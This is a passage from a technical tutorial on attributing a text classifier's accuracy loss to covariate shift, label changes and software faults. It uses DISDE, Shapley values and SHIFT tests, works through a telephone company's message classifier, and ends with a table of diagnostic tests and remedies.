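The last ten points, from 86% to 76%, come from differences between old and recent messages. Cai and colleagues divide such a loss into parts with a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). As described for the vaccine tweets, it compares labels only on texts that are common in both periods. These shared texts also serve as an intermediate step between the old texts and the new ones.

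Let E(texts, rule) be the classifier's error rate on a given mix of texts when the labels follow a given period's rule. Then

E(new, new) − E(old, old) = [E(shared, old) − E(old, old)] + [E(shared, new) − E(shared, old)] + [E(new, new) − E(shared, new)]

The intermediate quantities cancel, so the three differences always add up to the total loss. Each suggests a different remedy:

| Part of the loss | When it is large | Suggested remedy |
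|---|---|---|
| From old to shared texts | Familiar but difficult texts have become more common | Reweight the old training data |
| From old to new labels, on shared texts | Similar texts now have different labels | Label new data or give the model more information |
| From shared to new texts | The model does badly on texts that were rare or absent in training | Collect and label such texts, then retrain |

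Cai and colleagues tested these remedies on models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. One model, trained on West Virginia data without education, was right 70% of the time there but only 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Using DISDE, they attributed much of the loss to differences between the states in whether similar people had jobs. Adding education to the model's inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

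Another model was trained only on people aged 25 or under. DISDE attributed most of the model's drop in accuracy on the general population to people unlike those in its training data, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were overrepresented in training but not the only group, more of the drop came from difficult cases of kinds the model had already seen, and reweighting the original training data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers constructed these shifts. They compared each remedy only with the original model, so the results do not show that a different remedy would have done worse.

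### Estimating the parts with a domain classifier

DISDE can't sample the shared texts directly, so it reweights the old and new ones. A domain classifier, trained on equal numbers of both, estimates the probability p that a text is new. Each old text gets the weight p, and each new text gets the weight 1 − p. Texts that clearly belong to their own period therefore count very little compared with texts that could have come from either.

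Suppose the telephone company's domain classifier uses only a message's length and topic. These are the results with the live software and the current labels:

| Messages | Share of old | Share of recent | Probability of being recent | Accuracy, old | Accuracy, recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, known topic | 70% | 45% | 0.39 | 89% | 88% |
| Long, known topic | 30% | 30% | 0.50 | 79% | 78% |
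| Smart watches | 0% | 25% | 1.00 | none | 52% |

The reweighted accuracy of the old messages is

(0.70 × 0.39 × 89 + 0.30 × 0.50 × 79) / (0.70 × 0.39 + 0.30 × 0.50) = 85.5%

The same calculation for the recent messages uses weights of 0.61, 0.50 and 0, and gives 84.5%. Accuracy therefore falls half a point, from 86% on the old messages to 85.5% on the shared ones, because long messages make up a larger share of the known topics. It falls another point, to 84.5%, because the classifier does worse on recent messages than on similar old ones. The last 8.5 points, down to 76% on all recent messages, come from messages unlike the old ones. The remedy for that part is to label messages about smart watches and retrain.

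The one percentage point attributed to different labels is due either to chance or to a change within the groups, such as more complicated complaints, which a domain classifier limited to length and topic would miss. It is not evidence of concept shift. The same annotators labelled all the messages without seeing the dates, so an identical message would tend to get the same label in either period.

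If the company had run DISDE before the replay and relabelling tests, its estimate of the accuracy lost to changed labels would have been about six points instead of one. DISDE's suggested remedies, new labels and new features, would not have repaired the server.

Cai and colleagues also caution against relying too heavily on the exact split between the two parts that come from a different mix of texts. Shared texts can be defined in several reasonable ways, although they found that the choice made little difference to their conclusions. With text, a greater danger is that the domain classifier separates old messages from recent ones too well. If a phrase such as "Sent from my phone" identified every recent message, almost no messages would count as shared.

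The method can also use a description of each text, such as its label or a network's internal features, instead of the text itself. Using the label measures how much of the loss comes from changed class proportions. Using internal features can help explain why a remedy failed. Cai and colleagues examined a satellite image classifier that researchers had trained to produce similar features for old and new images. Less of its loss came from unfamiliar features, but more came from familiar features that now went with different labels, so it did no better than a classifier trained in the ordinary way. Fomin's version of this remedy for prompt classifiers may have failed for a similar reason.

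### How the order changes the shares

The main table shows a loss of two points from known topics and eight from smart watches because the company replaced the old messages on known topics first. If it had added the messages about smart watches first, accuracy would have fallen from 86% to 0.75 × 86 + 0.25 × 52 = 77.5%, a loss of 8.5 points, and replacing the messages on known topics would have accounted for the other 1.5. Both calculations are correct and give a total loss of ten points.

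The difference is larger when two causes make each other worse. Suppose the software fault cuts off long messages, and customers write long messages about watches because they describe both the watch and the phone. The company runs the old and current software on both sets of messages, using the current labels throughout:

| | Old software | Current software |
|---|---|---|
| Old messages | 88% | 86% |
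| Recent messages | 80% | 76% |

The fault lowers accuracy by two points on old messages and four on recent ones. It therefore accounts for two of the 12 points if the software changes first, and four if the messages change first. The change in messages accounts for the other ten or eight. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an extreme example from finance, where whichever of two factors comes first gets all the credit. Something similar would happen here if every misclassified message were both cut off and about a watch, and either problem alone were enough to cause the error.

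The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, removes this dependence by averaging over all possible orders:

share of a cause = average fall in accuracy when that cause is added, over all orders

Here the fault gets (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 points and the change in messages gets (10 + 8) / 2 = 9. The shares still add up to 12 points, and a change that never affects accuracy gets zero. A share can also be negative, because some changes make a classifier more accurate.

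*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applied Shapley values to falls in model performance. An earlier paper, *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), had used them to explain changes in the data, but a large change in the data may have no effect on a particular model. Zhang and colleagues estimate performance under each combination of old and new conditions by reweighting the old data. In one test, they removed some older patients from the training data, trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care in the American Midwest, and applied it in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Training on more data from older patients removed 36.6% of the increase and worked better than adding the few available records from the South.

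This estimate has two requirements that text often fails to meet. First, the new data must lie within the range of the old. Messages about watches do not, because the old data has none to reweight. Second, the researchers must know which variables influence which others. This generally cannot be determined from the data alone, as with the choice between label shift and covariate shift.

A company that can measure each combination directly, as in the table above, avoids the first problem but may need many measurements. With k causes there are 2ᵏ combinations, so three causes need eight measurements and ten need 1,024. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe the same difficulty in bank forecasts and add that every combination must be possible and meaningful. For the telephone company, "recent messages with the old labelling rule" is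 possible only if someone can still apply the old guideline to messages about watches. If nobody can, Mei and Lin would advise treating the labels and the messages as one cause.

For most companies, considering the causes in a single fixed order is enough to find the main ones, as long as they report the order with each cause's share of the drop. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) compares this approach with Shapley values, which average over orders. A fixed order needs far fewer estimates, but it ignores how a cause's effect depends on what has already changed.

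The company can't use either kind of share to predict how much a repair will gain. The fault has a Shapley share of three points and lowered accuracy on the old messages by two, but repairing it now would raise production accuracy by four, from 76% to 80%. To estimate the gain from a repair, the company should undo that change alone under current conditions.

### Looking for groups with a large loss

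A small average loss can hide a large one in a particular group. The two-point loss on known topics, for example, could be a ten-point loss on a fifth of those messages. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of tests called SHIFT to find such groups. The user chooses the smallest group size that matters and the largest acceptable loss. One test checks whether any group that large has lost more than the acceptable amount because of covariate shift, and another checks for outcome shift, the paper's term for concept shift.

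SHIFT uses part of the data to find the group that seems most affected and the rest to test whether that group's loss is real. Using separate data for the test prevents the search from producing false alarms. If either test finds an affected group, further tests check whether changes in just a few variables could explain the loss.

Singh and colleagues tried the method on a toxic-comment classifier. Its accuracy was 1.3% lower on comments that mentioned women than on other comments, a gap many developers would ignore. They looked for groups that made up at least 5% of comments and had lost more than 5% in accuracy. The p-value was 0.00 for covariate shift and 0.83 for outcome shift, so at least one group had lost much more than the average, and the loss came from a different mix of comments. In the affected group, comments that mentioned women were more often about politics, society, race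 and identity.

The result for outcome shift does not prove that the labels were consistent. In one simulation, the researchers put an outcome shift in a small group, and the test detected it in only 56% of runs. The comparison was also between two kinds of comment, so it does not measure change over time.

Another case from Singh and colleagues shows how a software problem can look like both kinds of shift. A model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital was 6.1% less accurate at a second hospital. Using SHIFT, they found groups affected by covariate shift and by outcome shift, and the number of emergency visits was the leading explanation for both. They then discovered that the two hospitals' software extracted this number differently. After they corrected the difference, the test for covariate shift no longer showed a significant loss.

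The telephone company could use SHIFT on known topics, but SHIFT would not discover the watches because it considers only groups that occur in both the old and the new data. The company would also need more labels, because Singh and colleagues recommend at least 100 examples in the smallest group of interest, and a fifth of the recent messages on known topics is only 75.

### Choosing the repairs

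There is some evidence that a remedy matched to the cause works better than general retraining. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) tested a model that estimates an aircraft's position from flight-simulator images. When a faulty sensor was the cause, replacing it reduced the error more than retraining the model on all the data. In another case from Singh and colleagues, the AUC of a model that predicted health insurance coverage rose from 0.692 to 0.730 after general retraining and to 0.748 after an update limited to the affected group. The intervals for the two updates overlap, so the limited update's advantage could be due to chance.

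Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* that the same symptom can need different remedies. If a diagnosis becomes more common in hospital records because the patients are different, retraining may help. If doctors have only started recording it differently, it may be better to change how the hospital collects the data. Similarly, the telephone company should find out why a kind of message has become more common before it retrains.

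The company repairs the server first, because this is cheap and raises production accuracy to 80%. The repair also raises accuracy on smart watches from 52% to about 62%, since many of the damaged messages were about them. The company then labels more messages about watches. The repaired system scores 86% on known topics, and if retraining raised accuracy on watches to the same level, overall accuracy would rise from 80% to 86%. Before paying for thousands of labels, the company should measure annotator agreement on a few of these messages and use the retraining test to see how much a fresh model gains.

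Finally, the company chooses between the old and new labelling rules. If it keeps the new rules, it has to convert or replace the old training labels, which might recover about three more points and bring production accuracy to about 89%. The company should not expect a return to 94%, because the classifier never reached that accuracy on messages it had not seen.

The same approach works for other combinations of causes. The table lists the tests roughly in the order in which a company should consider them:

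| Finding | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interval for the fall includes zero | Chance | Label a larger random sample | None until the fall is confirmed |
| Held-out accuracy is well below training accuracy | Overfitting | Repeat on other held-out texts from the same period | Simplify the model or add training data |
| The old test score drops after duplicates are removed | Data leakage | Split the original texts first, then rebuild the features and retrain | Correct the old score and choose the model again |
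| Frozen texts get different answers from the live system | Software fault or changed model | Compare each processing step, allowing for normal variation | Repair the software or restore the model |
| Old texts get new labels, mostly in one direction, even with dates shown | Labelling drift | Compare with the normal rate of disagreement | Choose one rule and convert or replace the other labels |
| Old texts get their original labels back once annotators see the dates | Concept shift | Compare labels on similar texts from both periods | Label recent texts and retrain |
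| Class proportions change but recall in each class does not | Label shift | Count the classes in a random labelled sample | Correct the probabilities or the threshold |
| Difficult but familiar texts become more common | Covariate shift | Reweight the old test set to match the new texts | Reweight the training data or add difficult examples |
| Errors are concentrated in a new topic | Covariate shift outside the training range | Compare accuracy on old and new topics | Label texts on the new topic and retrain |
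| Accuracy is low throughout a new source | Domain change, often with different labels | Relabel samples from both sources under one guideline | Label texts from the new source and retrain |
| A fresh model with enough recent labels does no better | Harder texts or noisier labels | Measure annotator agreement in both periods | Clarify the guideline or send uncertain texts to people |
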